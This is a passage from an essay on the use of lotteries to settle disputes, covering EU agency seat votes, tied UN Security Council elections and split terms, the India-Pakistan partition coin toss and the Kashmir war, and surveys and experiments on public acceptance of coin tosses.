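The 2017 rules included a statement that they set no precedent, and the governments dropped lots at the next opportunity, in 2019, when they had to choose a home for the European Labour Authority, a new agency for workers who cross borders within the EU. The Council of the EU's *Procedure for the selection of the seat of the European Labour Authority* (2019) expressly rules out drawing lots. If two cities tied in the final round, the ministers were to wait at least an hour before voting again, and to repeat this until one city had a majority.

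Britain was still a member and voted, so there were 28 voters and a tie was possible without an abstention. But Bratislava won in the first round with 15 votes, according to Agence Europe, against 7 for Nicosia and 3 each for Riga and Sofia.

The 2019 document gives no reason for the ban. The draw had worked in practice, since it had produced a decision within the deadline and the agency was moving to Amsterdam. The governments may have wanted to avoid more lawsuits, or simply disliked how a draw looked. Unlike lots, an hour's pause also gives the finalists time to find out what a wavering government would like in return for its vote, but it doesn't guarantee that the voting will end.

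The plans for choosing the seat of the Anti-Money Laundering Authority again included drawing lots. After the judgments of 2022, governments could no longer treat the choice as theirs alone, and this was the first seat they chose together with the European Parliament, as Bion notes in *EU Council and European Parliament will attempt to reach agreement*. The Parliament and the Council had 27 votes each, and a city needed a majority of the votes cast, or 28 if all 54 were cast.

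The Council wanted its members to vote as a bloc, so it needed a way to choose one city beforehand. The Council of the EU's draft *Internal Council process for the selection of the seat* (January 2024) closely followed the three rounds of 2017 and again provided for lots to break a tie in the last round. With all 27 governments then bound to vote for the same city, that city would have needed only one vote from the Parliament to win, so a draw inside the Council could have come close to deciding the seat.

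If the Council and the Parliament deadlocked, the governments would keep voting for their city and, after at least five rounds without a result, discuss what to do. The draft does not provide for a draw in this case. Its drafters were thus willing to let chance decide between two member states, but not between the Council and a rival institution. This makes some sense, because a government that loses a draw to another government may win the next one, whereas the Council and the Parliament were also working out how much power each would have over later seats.

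Frankfurt won the joint vote of February 2024 in the first round, so no tie-break was needed. It received 28 votes, ahead of Madrid with 16, Paris with 6 and Rome with 4, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

In February 2026, the two institutions agreed on a joint procedure for choosing the EU Customs Authority's host city. Each would shortlist two of the nine candidate cities. If a joint meeting did not produce a winner, they would hold up to three secret ballots, according to MLex's *EU Parliament, countries agree on selection process for customs authority* (2026). The MLex summary mentions no tie-break.

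## Tied elections to the UN Security Council

In June 2016, Italy and the Netherlands each won 95 votes for the same seat on the United Nations Security Council. They split the two-year term instead of drawing lots, and each served one year. Seventeen months later, they tied again, and Amsterdam beat Milan in the draw for the medicines agency.

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise military action. Five countries sit on it permanently and can veto its resolutions. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other members, originally six and now ten, for two-year terms. Elected members have no veto, but governments lobby hard for the seats.

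### When the rules allow a draw

The General Assembly's rules provide for drawing lots in some elections, but not in those to the Security Council. Rule 93 of the *Rules of Procedure* covers elections for a single place. If nobody wins the first ballot, the top two candidates go into a second. If they tie and the place requires only a simple majority, the Assembly's president draws lots. If it requires a two-thirds majority, the Assembly keeps voting. After three inconclusive ballots, members may vote for any eligible state. After three more, the choice narrows to the top two again, and the cycle repeats until a candidate wins. Rule 94, which covers elections to several places at once, has the same cycle and does not mention lots.

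Security Council seats require a two-thirds majority, so ties are never settled by drawing lots. The rules include no explanation for treating these elections differently from those decided by simple majority, but a tie means much less when the winner needs two-thirds. Under a simple majority, two tied candidates are each one vote from winning. When Italy and the Netherlands tied in 2016, each was 32 votes short. Drawing lots would have seated a state that half the voters had just voted against, although the purpose of the two-thirds rule is to let a little over a third of them keep a state out. The tie was also close to an accident, since the Netherlands had led by 96 to 95 in the previous ballot. That lead would have won it the seat under a simple majority but left it far short of two-thirds.

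Further voting often produces a winner, because members gradually switch their votes to the leader. In a contest in June 2026, Kyrgyzstan led the Philippines by 105 votes to 85 in the first round and won by 142 to 49 in the fourth (Louis, 2026, *Kyrgyzstan elected to succeed Pakistan on UNSC after four rounds of voting*). When neither candidate pulls ahead, voting can go on for months.

### Poland's second year

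The original Charter of the United Nations gave three of the first six elected members only one year, so that half the seats would come up for election each year. The verbatim record published by the United Nations (1946) shows that lots settled only one of the longer terms, although many accounts, including the Procedure of the UN Security Council's *States serving one year or a “split term” on the Security Council*, describe all three one-year members as chosen by lot.

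On 12 January 1946, after electing the six members, the Assembly voted on which three should stay for two years. Before announcing the count, the Assembly's president, Paul-Henri Spaak of Belgium, asked whether a simple majority was enough. The delegates voted 30 to 5 that it was. Brazil had won 41 of the 47 valid votes and Australia 31, so both got the longer term, though Australia would have been one vote short of a two-thirds majority. The Netherlands and Poland went into a second ballot for the last two-year term and tied at 25 votes, with one spoiled paper. Spaak asked if anyone wished to comment on the procedure, put two slips in the ballot box and drew Poland's.

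Earlier that afternoon, Australia and Canada had competed for the sixth seat itself, which required a two-thirds majority of 34 votes. Australia led 28 to 23 on the third ballot, and voting would have continued if Canada had not withdrawn.

The draw between Poland and the Netherlands seems to have upset nobody, probably in part because the stakes were low. Both states already had a year on the Council, so the loser would still serve. Similarly, the first judges of the World Court already had seats when lots decided which of them served three, six or nine years, according to a New Zealand government report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

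### Drawing for the first turn

By 1955 the Cold War had made these elections much harder to settle. That year the Philippines and Yugoslavia competed for a seat that an informal 1946 agreement had reserved for Eastern Europe. According to the BBC's *Yugoslavia wins UN vote*, the United States and Latin America backed the Philippines, arguing that Asia deserved more seats, while the Soviet bloc, Britain and most of Western Europe backed Yugoslavia. Each camp could stop the other from reaching a two-thirds majority, and after 34 ballots neither had won.

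On the evening of 16 December, the day the session was due to close, the Assembly's president announced a deal. The two candidates had drawn lots in his office, and the Philippines had lost and withdrawn. The Assembly would elect Yugoslavia for two years, Yugoslavia would resign after one, and the Assembly would then elect the Philippines for the second. Hobbes had recommended nearly the same arrangement for things that people cannot divide, with the parties taking turns and drawing lots for the first turn.

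The draw decided only which country would serve first, but going first was an advantage. Yugoslavia would be assured of its year as soon as the Assembly voted. The Philippines would have to rely on Yugoslavia to resign and on two-thirds of the members to vote for it a year later. Peru's delegate pointed out this inequality during the debate.

At least 17 delegations objected or expressed reservations, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections* (2016). A few objected to drawing lots. Australia's delegate said that the Assembly should not use lots in any case, and Uruguay's recalled that his country had once refused to draw them in a similar deadlock among the Latin American states. Far more delegations objected to promising a vote a year ahead, according to the United Nations record of the debate. "No government can say it will be in office next year," said India's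 delegate, Krishna Menon. The British and American delegates replied that nobody was asking for a legal commitment, only for fair play.

The deal failed when the Assembly voted. Yugoslavia got 34 of the 40 votes it needed, and 19 members voted for the Philippines even though it had withdrawn. The president released both candidates from the agreement. The Philippines had lost the draw and could now have resumed its campaign, but it told him that it still felt bound in honour.

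Four days later, on the 36th ballot, Yugoslavia won with 43 votes. It served through 1956 and gave up the seat as agreed. *Decision by Italy and Netherlands to split 2017-2018 Council term*, Sievers and Daws's 2016 update to their handbook on the Council's procedure, reports that the Philippines won the by-election with one vote to spare. The United Nations record of the Council's meeting on 11 January 1957 shows a Filipino delegate in the chair.

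### Five ballots and an hour's break

Split terms became a common way out of a deadlock, and governments resorted to them sooner.

| Term | First year | Second year | Inconclusive ballots before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–57 | Yugoslavia | Philippines | 34 |
| 1960–61 | Poland | Turkey | about 50 |
| 1961–62 | Liberia | Ireland | 13 |
| 1962–63 | Romania | Philippines | 9 |
| 1964–65 | Czechoslovakia | Malaysia | 10 |
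| 2017–18 | Italy | Netherlands | 5 |

The practice lapsed after the Council grew from 11 members to 15 in the mid-1960s, and in later deadlocks one candidate withdrew or the Assembly turned to a third country. Italy and the Netherlands revived it after a single day of voting. The minutes of the United Nations' *107th plenary meeting* (2016) show that after the 95–95 vote the president proposed a 20-minute break, which lasted an hour. The two foreign ministers came back with a plan for Italy to serve in 2017 and the Netherlands in 2018. Neither mentioned drawing lots or explained how they had decided who would go first.

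Two days later the Assembly elected Italy with 179 of 190 valid ballots. Russia and Egypt wrote to the president that the split should not become a precedent, because one-year terms would make the Council less effective. In June 2017 the Assembly elected the Netherlands to the second year of the term with 184 votes (Sievers and Daws, 2017, *General Assembly confirms Italy-Netherlands split term arrangement for 2017-2018*), and Italy later left the Council on schedule.

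### Why half a term beats a coin toss

On average, a coin toss for the seat would have given each country the same as the split, one year on the Council. A government that dislikes risk prefers the certain year. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which converts an amount of something into how much a person values having it. With a square-root function, four times as much of a thing is only twice as valuable. If a full term is worth 1, the two options compare as follows:

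- half a term for certain: √0.5 ≈ 0.71
- an even chance of a full term: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50

A draw would match the split for both countries only if each had a 71% chance of winning, which is impossible because their chances must add up to 100%. A government with these preferences should also prefer seven months on the Council to a coin toss for the full two years, since six months, a quarter of the term, is worth exactly 0.50, the same as the coin toss.

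The same function may explain why a draw was easier to accept in 1946. Poland and the Netherlands each had one year already and were competing for one more. Splitting the extra year would have given both 18 months, worth √0.75, or about 0.87. The draw gave each an even chance of one year or two, worth about 0.85 on average, so splitting would have been only slightly better.

The square root is only an illustration, and some governments might value a term differently. New Zealand's delegate, drawing on his country's time on the Council, argued in 1955 that a member needs the full two years to be useful. In 2016, Security Council Report questioned whether one year would be long enough for Italy or the Netherlands to achieve much. If the value of a term rises with the square of its length, half a term is worth only 0.25 and the coin toss is the better choice. Fearon's second assumption rules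 out such preferences.

A country does not, however, need a full two-year term to gain prestige from a seat. Both foreign ministers could announce that their country would sit on the Security Council. They could also present the deal as a sign of European unity, five days after Britain had voted to leave the EU. The Irish Times observed that either country would have taken the full term if it could have won it. If they had drawn lots, one minister would have had to report that a long campaign had failed. He could have blamed bad luck, as Sandro Gozi did over Milan, but a government gains more from a year on the Council than from having an excuse for losing.

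Sharing a term has disadvantages, some of which affect other countries. If Russia and Egypt were right about short terms, the rest of the Council would have been better off with a coin toss that gave it one member for two years. The candidates had little reason to care about this effect on the Council.

### When the first holder will not leave

Two countries cannot occupy a Council seat at once, but they can take turns holding it. The same is true of many other stakes that people call indivisible. A lottery is therefore an alternative to taking turns as well as to war, and cautious governments will often prefer to take turns. This does not work if moving the thing costs too much, as with a medicines agency and its 890 staff, or if custom forbids alternation, as Fearon thought it did with kings.

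They also fail if the first holder can refuse to leave. Suppose that A and B, the two states disputing an island, agree to hold it in equal turns indefinitely, and that each values a turn at δ times the one before it. When A's turn ends, it can hand over the island or stay and fight. Handing over gives A a share δ/(1 + δ) of the island's future value, while war would give it 48%, as before. A should therefore leave only if δ is above about 0.92, meaning that it values each turn almost as much as the one before. B, the weaker state, would get only 32% from a war, so it should leave when its own turn ends if δ is above 0.47.

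Taking turns can thus keep the peace where a single draw cannot, because a state that hands over the island expects to get it back, while the loser of a draw has no such prospect. Shorter turns help because they bring δ closer to 1.

But this assumes that holding the island does not make a state stronger. If A uses its turn to build forts and raises its chance of winning a war from 60% to just over 62.5%, war becomes worth more than half of the island's future value. A would then refuse to leave, however patient it was, because equal turns can never give it more than half. B would foresee this and refuse to let A go first.

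A Council seat gives its holder no advantage comparable to holding a fort. Italy could lawfully have stayed for the second year because the Assembly had elected it for a full term, but it could have gained only that year, since a retiring member cannot stand for immediate re-election. Staying would have broken a public promise to a close ally, in front of nearly every government whose vote Italy might need in later elections. In all six split terms, the first country left and the second served the remaining year.

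The country that took the second year also depended on the General Assembly, which had not promised to elect it. In 1956 the Philippines came within two votes of losing its half of the term. It accepted the second year again a few years later, in the deal with Romania.

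## India and Pakistan, 1947 to 1949: a coin toss for a carriage and a war for Kashmir

When British rule in India ended in August 1947, the new states of India and Pakistan had to divide nearly everything the old government had owned, from the army to inkpots. They couldn't share things by taking turns, because neither expected the other to return anything that crossed the border. They used fixed percentages, valuations, arbitration and, by most accounts, at least one coin toss to divide the assets, but by the end of October they were fighting over Kashmir.

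### The viceroy's carriages

Officials could divide most goods by number or by price. India took 82.5% of the cash and Pakistan 17.5%, and they split movable goods 80 to 20, according to *Partition and The 55 crore issue* (Ambhekar, 2015). The Partition Council, the joint body in charge, could not agree on general principles for dividing assets and debts. It sent the question to an arbitration tribunal, according to an August 1947 newspaper story reprinted by Dawn (2022). In Bengal, officials decided that an elephant called Joymoni was worth one station wagon, so West Bengal (in India) got the car and East Bengal (in Pakistan) got the elephant. Joymoni was in West Bengal at the time. She stayed there for ten months, after which West Bengal asked for 1,900 rupees for her upkeep, according to *Half a Legacy* (Kapoor, 2025).

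The viceroy's ceremonial carriages caused more trouble. The best account is the military historian Hamid Hussain's profile *Sahibzada Yaqub Khan*, published by Brown Pundits. The two states had to divide the viceroy's mounted bodyguard, among other units. Major Yaqub Khan, for Pakistan, and Major Gobind Singh, for India, went to the stables to share out its property, and Peter Howes, an aide to the last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, arbitrated. They tossed a coin for the gold carriage, and India won.

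The story seems to go back to *Freedom at Midnight*, a popular history that Larry Collins and Dominique Lapierre published in 1975, 28 years after the event. Hussain lists the book among his sources. The retellings differ. Trikha (2025), in *Horrors of Partition*, describes twelve carriages, six gold and six silver, and several days of argument over which state should have which set, and calls Howes "Peter Hodge". Rediff (2024) and Indian Defence Review describe a single carriage. Rediff says only that India "is believed to have won the toss", and Indian Defence Review gets Yaqub Khan's name wrong. *Tape 42*, a set of notes from a 1997 interview with Yaqub Khan, confirms that he served in the bodyguard and led its Muslim half to Pakistan, so he could have taken part.

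The toss probably happened, but the details are somewhat doubtful because stories about the partition tend to change as people retell them. In Ambhekar's version, officials divided a library's encyclopaedia by giving each side alternate volumes. Kapoor says in one passage that they split encyclopaedias at the letter P, and in another that they split them at M.

The toss had higher stakes if there was only one carriage, because the loser would have got nothing. If there were two sets, the loser still got the silver one, and the coin decided only who got the better set, much as the draw between Yugoslavia and the Philippines decided only who would sit on the Security Council first. Writers attribute the version with two sets to the book, so it is probably closer to the original.

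The coin toss for the carriage was about as easy as a lottery settlement between states can be. The two officers came from the same unit, an arbitrator was present, and no parliament had to approve the result. Even odds were also generous to Pakistan, whose usual share of movable goods was a fifth. The carriages were already in Delhi, and because India won, it never had to let the gold set leave the country. The toss therefore hardly tested whether the side in possession would obey the result.

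Even these officers did not toss a coin for everything. Ambhekar reports, again from *Freedom at Midnight*, that one ceremonial horn was left over. Cutting it in half would have ruined it, and giving it to either state would have started a quarrel, so Mountbatten's aide kept it as a souvenir.

### Fourteen months in Kashmir

In Pakistan, Yaqub Khan commanded the governor general's bodyguard before the army sent him to the war in Kashmir. His elder brother Yunus had stayed in the Indian army, which sent him to the same front.

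Jammu and Kashmir was a princely state with a Muslim majority and a Hindu ruler, Maharaja Hari Singh. According to UNMOGIP, the United Nations observer mission there, the partition law left the state free to join either country. The maharaja put off choosing. On 22 October 1947, tribal militias crossed into the state from Pakistan. Indian military sources describe a plan, backed by the Pakistani army, for twenty militias of a thousand men each; Pakistani sources deny that this plan existed. The militias reached Baramulla, on the way to the capital, Srinagar, and stopped to plunder it. The maharaja asked India for help and signed his state over to it on 26 October, and India flew troops into Srinagar.

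The fighting lasted until 1 January 1949. By then at least 1,100 Indian soldiers, about 1,000 Pakistani soldiers and perhaps 5,000 tribesmen and rebels had died. Pakistan held roughly a third of the state and India held the rest.

The two disputes differed in too many ways for a comparison to show why India and Pakistan tossed a coin over the carriages but went to war over Kashmir. Kashmir had inhabitants, and many people on both sides came to see it as part of a homeland that no government could trade away. India had the maharaja's signature and Pakistan could point to the Muslim majority, whereas nobody had a strong claim to the gold set of carriages. Two majors could settle the carriages on the spot, while Kashmir involved two cabinets, a maharaja, a rebellion in the west of the state and soon the Security Council. Any one of these differences might explain why there was no draw for Kashmir.

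The war is a better test of the idea that fighting is a costly lottery. In the simple model, both states suffer losses by fighting, and one wins everything. The war in Kashmir instead ended with a ceasefire line dividing the territory. Negotiated endings are common in wars between states. Barbara Walter found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended at the bargaining table, compared with 20% of civil wars. The all-or-nothing model fits civil wars better, because one side usually destroys, expels or subdues the other.

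India and Pakistan could keep changing how much effort they put into the war, whereas players in the laboratory contests chose their effort once and a computer then determined the outcome. Pakistan held back its regular troops at first, partly because British generals still commanded both armies and refused to let those troops join the fighting. The two commanders spoke by telephone every day and tried to limit the fighting. Pakistani regulars joined the war only in 1948. In January of that year the Security Council set up a commission to investigate and mediate, and in April it recommended a plebiscite.

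The war also affected agreements the two states had already made. India owed Pakistan 750 million rupees as Pakistan's share of the cash. Kapoor writes that India paid 200 million in August 1947 but withheld the other 550 million in January 1948 because it was concerned that Pakistan would spend it on the war. Gandhi began a fast in protest on 13 January, and the cabinet released the money two days later.

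### How fighting changes the estimates

R. Harrison Wagner, in *Bargaining and War* (2000), objected to theories that treat war as what happens when bargaining stops. He borrowed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's distinction between absolute war, which goes on until one side is disarmed, and the limited wars that states usually fight. Wagner argued that a state fights a limited war to change its opponent's opinion of how an absolute war would end. The two sides can settle once their opinions are close enough.

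Suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and that a full-scale war would destroy a tenth of its value, leaving the winner with 90. Nobody is sure how good A's army is. If it is good, A would win a full-scale war 80% of the time, and if it is poor, only 40% of the time. A thinks there is a 75% chance that its army is good, and B thinks there is a 25% chance. A therefore puts its chance of winning at 70%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A expects a war to bring it 63, and B expects 45. Those add up to 108, which is more than the territory is worth, so no settlement can satisfy both of them, whether they divide the territory or draw lots for it.

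Now suppose the two sides fight some small battles, which do little damage but give evidence of whether A's army is good. A good army wins three in four of these battles, and a poor one wins one in four. After each battle, both sides use Bayes' rule to update the odds that A's army is good, multiplying them by three if A wins and dividing them by three if A loses.

| Battles A has lost | A's estimate of its chance in a full war | B's estimate of A's chance | War looks worth to A | War looks worth to B | Total |
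|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 63 | 45 | 108 |
| One | 60% | 44% | 54 | 50 | 104 |
| Two | 50% | 41% | 45 | 53 | 98 |

After two defeats for A, the total has fallen below 100, and the two states can make peace by giving A about 46% of the territory. Two victories for A would also have led to peace, on terms much better for A. One victory and one defeat would have left them where they started.

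Now that fighting has brought their estimates together, the two states could also agree to draw lots, with A's chance at about 46%. But if they can divide the territory, they no longer need a lottery, because they can use the same shared estimate to agree on a border.

The problem is harder for real governments because they have secrets as well as opinions. Branislav Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) models states that fight and make offers at the same time, and each can learn from both. Battle results are much harder to fake than offers. Even so, the states in the model learn more from the offers an opponent makes and rejects than from the battlefield, and they settle before either has won. Powell's own *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) replaces the single lottery with a series of rounds of fighting. Either side may collapse in each round,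 and a side that holds out reveals something about its strength.

This explanation fits Kashmir badly in one way. If secret strength were the main cause of war, India and Pakistan should have been among the rivals least likely to fight, because few can have known each other's armies so well. Until that summer the two armies had been one. About 260,000 soldiers went to India and 140,000 to Pakistan, according to Trikha, and many of the officers had served together.

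They knew much less about everything else. In the summer of 1947 nobody knew whether the maharaja would sign, whether the militias would reach Srinagar before Indian troops did, or how far the British generals would let either side go. The war settled those questions. But the early fighting also looks like a race to take possession, and states can have a reason to race even when they agree about who is stronger.

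Slantchev's model also helps explain why Pakistan fought despite having the smaller army. In the model, a state may start fighting without believing it will win, because it may only want better terms. If Pakistan had accepted the maharaja's decision, it would have had no part of Kashmir. It ended the war with about a third.

(India ended it with about two-thirds of the territory and had begun with about two-thirds of the soldiers. A bargaining theorist might like that, but it is probably a coincidence. Much of the fighting on the Pakistani side was done by men who were not in the army at all, and mountains had a good deal to do with where it stopped.)

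### A lottery among ceasefire lines

None of this defeats Powell's equivalence between a war and a costless draw, which holds for any wasteful process, however complicated. It extends quite easily to wars that end in partition. Suppose both governments had agreed in October 1947 that a war would leave India with:

- all of Kashmir, with a probability of 20%;
- two-thirds of it, with a probability of 50%;
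- one-third of it, with a probability of 30%.

The two governments could have written the first outcome on two slips of paper, the second on five and the third on three, and then drawn one. Each side would have had the same chances as in the war, and several thousand people would have lived. Governments that dislike risk could have done better still by skipping the draw and giving India the average share, about 63% of the territory. So when a war is likely to end in partition, a lottery is better than fighting, but agreeing on a division is usually better than a lottery.

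A complicated war still has a set of possible endings, each with some probability, so complexity is not in itself much of an objection to a lottery. The stronger objection is that the two sides would not agree on what to write on the slips, and complexity gives them more to disagree about. In the island example, they had to agree on one number. India and Pakistan would have had to agree on a list of possible borders and a probability for each, at a time when the most important facts depended on a maharaja who had not made up his mind.

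Both governments would also have had the usual motive to bluff about the odds. Pakistan could hardly have argued for better odds by citing an invasion it denied planning.

### Overconfidence and having tried

States can also disagree without any secrets, because people think too well of themselves. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had volunteers play the leaders of rival countries in a simulated conflict. Before playing, the volunteers on average expected to do better than most of the others, which cannot be true of a whole group. The more overconfident volunteers were also more likely to attack without provocation. Real cabinets have a general staff, and good advisers may correct some of this overconfidence, but they may also share it because armies do not usually promote officers for doubting that they can win.

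A leader who thinks that the result of a war depends on skill and determination, and that the country has plenty of both, will not accept odds based on the number of soldiers. Such a leader will assume that a 60% chance of winning applies to an average general and expect to do better. This is hard to argue with because skill and determination do affect the result. For example, the line dividing Kashmir might now run somewhere else if the militias had not stopped at Baramulla.

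But overconfidence rules out a negotiated border as easily as a lottery. If A thinks that war is worth 64, it will refuse a 60% share of the territory as well as a 60% chance of getting all of it. Overconfidence therefore helps explain why states fight, but is less useful for explaining why states that settle almost never do so by lottery.

The feeling of control may matter more here than the estimate of success. In an experiment from *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When she later asked how much they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, though the chances of winning were identical. At least one later team failed to reproduce the effect, so the size of the gap should not be taken too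 seriously. Still, the experiment suggests why a government might prefer a negotiation to a draw with the same average result. A negotiator can always hope to gain another few miles of territory through a better argument or a longer night of talks, but neither side can improve its chances in a draw once they have fixed the odds.

Some people may also value having fought, whatever the result. Return to the island, where war is worth 48 to A and 32 to B and destroys 20. Suppose that A values the knowledge that it did everything it could at a, and B values the same thing at b. War is now worth 48 + a to A and 32 + b to B. A draw can satisfy both only if

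(48 + a) + (32 + b) ≤ 100, or a + b ≤ 20.

No draw will be acceptable to both parties if the total value they place on having fought is greater than what the war would destroy. This can happen even if only one side values having fought. If B values it at 25 and A at nothing, B wants at least a 57% chance of winning the draw and A still wants at least 48%, which adds up to 105%.

This argument is correct but a little too convenient. Anyone can explain any war afterwards by saying that the parties must have valued the fight, and that value is hard to measure separately. It should also matter less as wars become more destructive, because the sum on the right-hand side grows with the damage. The argument is most plausible for small wars and for people who expect to lose and would rather lose fighting, and less plausible for a cabinet choosing between drawing lots and the destruction of its own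 cities.

### A division that neither side had to accept

In July 1949, military delegations from both countries met in Karachi to mark out the ceasefire line. The *Karachi Agreement* (1949) treats the line as part of the suspension of fighting, and includes a statement by the UN commission that the parties could consider the line separately from the later parts of a settlement. Neither government had to renounce its claim to the part of Kashmir the other held, and neither did.

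The ceasefire let each government keep what it held and go on claiming the rest, which was very useful to both. A lottery could not have offered this, because a draw for Kashmir would have been pointless unless the loser agreed beforehand to renounce its claim. India and Pakistan fought again in 1965 and 1971, but the division has lasted. UNMOGIP notes that the Line of Control they agreed on in 1972 followed the 1949 ceasefire line with minor deviations.

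Once the ceasefire line existed, India and Pakistan had even less reason to draw lots for the whole territory. India held about two-thirds of the state. If every part was equally valuable, India should have accepted a draw only with at least a two-in-three chance of winning, and Pakistan only with at least a one-in-three chance. Those chances add up to 100%, so a draw acceptable to both would have left neither better off on average, while exposing both to an enormous risk. A lottery before the fighting could have spared them the war, but by 1949 they had already fought it.

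The same reasoning applied to the plebiscite. By the end of 1948 both governments had accepted in principle that the people of Kashmir should vote on which country to join. The losing country would have had to give up the part of Kashmir it held. If the two governments had agreed on how the vote was likely to go, at most one could have expected to gain from it. Under the Security Council's plan of April 1948, Pakistan was to withdraw its fighters first and India was then to reduce its forces. The two governments never agreed on how to carry out the withdrawals, and the vote never took place.

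Even so, both governments had formally agreed to a vote in which they might lose all of Kashmir, and neither is known to have considered drawing lots. A government that lost the vote could at least have told its public that the Kashmiris had chosen the other country, whereas after losing a draw it could have pointed only to chance.

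## Swiss waste sites and censured judges: the demand for reasons

In 1993, when four communities were still under consideration as sites for Switzerland's low- and mid-level nuclear waste, interviewers asked people across the country how the site should be chosen. Only 26% of respondents found a lottery that gave every technically suitable site the same chance acceptable. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997) compared the lottery with six other methods in *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions*.

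| Method | Found it acceptable | Could a community refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate until a community agrees | 70.4% | Yes |
| Current procedure (experts choose, community and canton can veto) | 57.8% | Yes |
| Foreign experts decide | 34.9% | No |
| National referendum | 33.5% | No |
| Lottery | 26.2% | No |
| Compensate a community that volunteers | 20.4% | Yes |
| Choose the community that would pay least to avoid it | 2.9% | No |

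The two most popular methods let a community refuse the waste. The foreign experts, the referendum and the lottery could all force a community to take it, and the lottery did only seven to nine points worse than the other two. Much of the dislike of the lottery may therefore have come from the lack of a veto. But a veto alone did not make a method popular, since paying volunteers also let communities refuse and did worse than the lottery.

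Respondents also ranked the lottery fifth out of seven for safety, even though the interviewers had stressed that every method would choose only among technically feasible sites. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues conclude that people accept a lottery only once they are sure that every possible result is a competent one. In the seventeenth century, the University of Basel assigned professors to subjects by lot, assuming that they could all teach anything, and the mathematician Jakob Bernoulli taught medicine for a time as a result.

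The Swiss lottery nominally met this condition and was still unpopular. An Austrian survey that Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues cite asked respondents to suppose that the candidate communities were about equal on the criteria the respondents considered important. Even then, 62% called an equal-chance lottery unfair. Either people did not believe what the interviewers told them, or they wanted something more than competence.

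In June 1994, the community of Wolfenschiessen voted to take the waste, but the voters of its canton then turned the plan down. The power companies' waste cooperative now has a siting region for a deep repository, Nördlich Lägern. In a survey it commissioned, 66% of Swiss respondents said they would accept such a repository, according to Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*

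### Two judges and a football match

American judges have been disciplined for tossing coins. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes a Michigan judge who tossed one to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. The state's supreme court publicly reprimanded the judge for damaging trust in the judiciary. Another judge, in New York City, was censured for tossing a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. His critics did not argue that the sentence was wrong, and probably nobody would have noticed if he had announced either one without the coin.

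Sport has moved in the same direction. In 1968, Italy beat the Soviet Union on a coin toss in the semi-final of the European football championship, and penalty kicks later replaced the coin. Keren and Teigen think chance also decides most penalty shoot-outs, but that spectators see skill in them. The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* describes a more recent furore over a plan to use a coin toss to settle a match in camogie, an Irish stick-and-ball game.

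### One bed and two patients

Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments to find out when people will accept a coin toss as a way to decide. In the main scenario, a car crash leaves a woman of 69 and a man of 32 in critical condition, and the hospital has one free place in intensive care. The man caused the crash, which is an argument for saving the woman, but he also has many more years to live.

The experimenters asked one group of Dutch students which argument was stronger, and 59% judged the arguments equal. They asked another group what the doctors should do, and only 17% chose to toss a coin. The gap appeared again with a story about two men who needed the same kidney, one younger and the other more likely to survive the operation.

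| Story | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care, asked what would be fairest | 76% | 36% |
| Kidney transplant | 53% | 26% |
| Who should be first author of an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |
| Intensive care, neither doctor will give way | 72% | 48% |
| Intensive care, students reminded to look for a better option | 57% | 40% |

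The students who refused the coin were not necessarily inconsistent. If two arguments are equally strong, a doctor who picks the young man has not ignored a better one. But refusing the coin does not remove chance from the decision, because the outcome can still depend on which doctor is on duty. In the first experiment, 31 students would have saved the man, 17 would have saved the woman and 10 would have tossed. If the doctor on duty had been picked at random from those 58 students, the woman's chance of getting the bed would have been about 38%.

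The seriousness of the decision mattered a good deal. For an evening out, slightly more students chose the coin than judged the options equal, though the difference could have been due to chance. In one slightly less stark version of the medical story, the loser of the toss might live, because the hospital had a second, older unit where a patient had a 40% chance of survival, compared with 80% in the new one. Support for the coin was 29%, almost the same as the 31% in the original version.

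Deadlock made more of a difference. When the story described the two doctors as stubborn, support for the coin rose to 48%, from 23% in a comparison group. Removing the arguments had surprisingly little effect. Keren and Teigen replaced the patients with two middle-aged women and said nothing about who had caused the crash. Each student rated both this story and the original. In the first ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, the coin scored 3.0 for acceptability with the two women and 3.3 with the original patients. The score for the two women was higher, at 5.5, only among students who had rated the original story first.

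The wording had the largest effect. Only 30% of students would "toss a coin", but 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both patients "an equal chance". Another group compared a coin, a blind draw of names, a room number picked at random and a nurse's decision, and more of them ranked the coin first for fairness than any other option, so the students were not rejecting the coin as a bad random device. Most people seem to like the principle of an equal chance but dislike seeing someone carry it out.

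Students also rated the coin toss more highly when they had reason to suspect bias. Its average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 when the doctor allocating the kidney was distantly related to one of the patients. But students did not rate it clearly above giving the kidney to one of the two men. When the doctor was related to Robert, giving Robert the kidney scored 6.2 and tossing a coin scored 6.1.

The participants were mostly students answering questions about imaginary patients, often in groups of about 40, so the exact percentages do not mean much. The main result is more reliable, because support for the coin was between 17% and 31% in four versions of the basic intensive-care choice.

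People may also mind a coin less when somebody else tosses it. Keren and Teigen cite an experiment by Beattie and colleagues in which people imagined dividing an estate between two sisters who both wanted an antique piano. Asked which position they would rather be in, 63% wanted someone they knew to toss a coin, and 29% wanted to decide for themselves. (One of the two psychologists later settled the order of names on a joint article by coin. The colleague they asked to toss it was so uneasy that she had another person assign heads and tails.)

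### Voting against a lottery

The people in these studies had nothing to gain from their answers. Bouacida and Foucart (2022), in *Rituals of Reason*, put money at stake. They recruited 1,324 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them vote in groups on how to award $1.60 to half of the members. One option was always a lottery, in which participants bet on whether each of five digits in the next day's draw of a state lottery would be odd or even. The other option varied:

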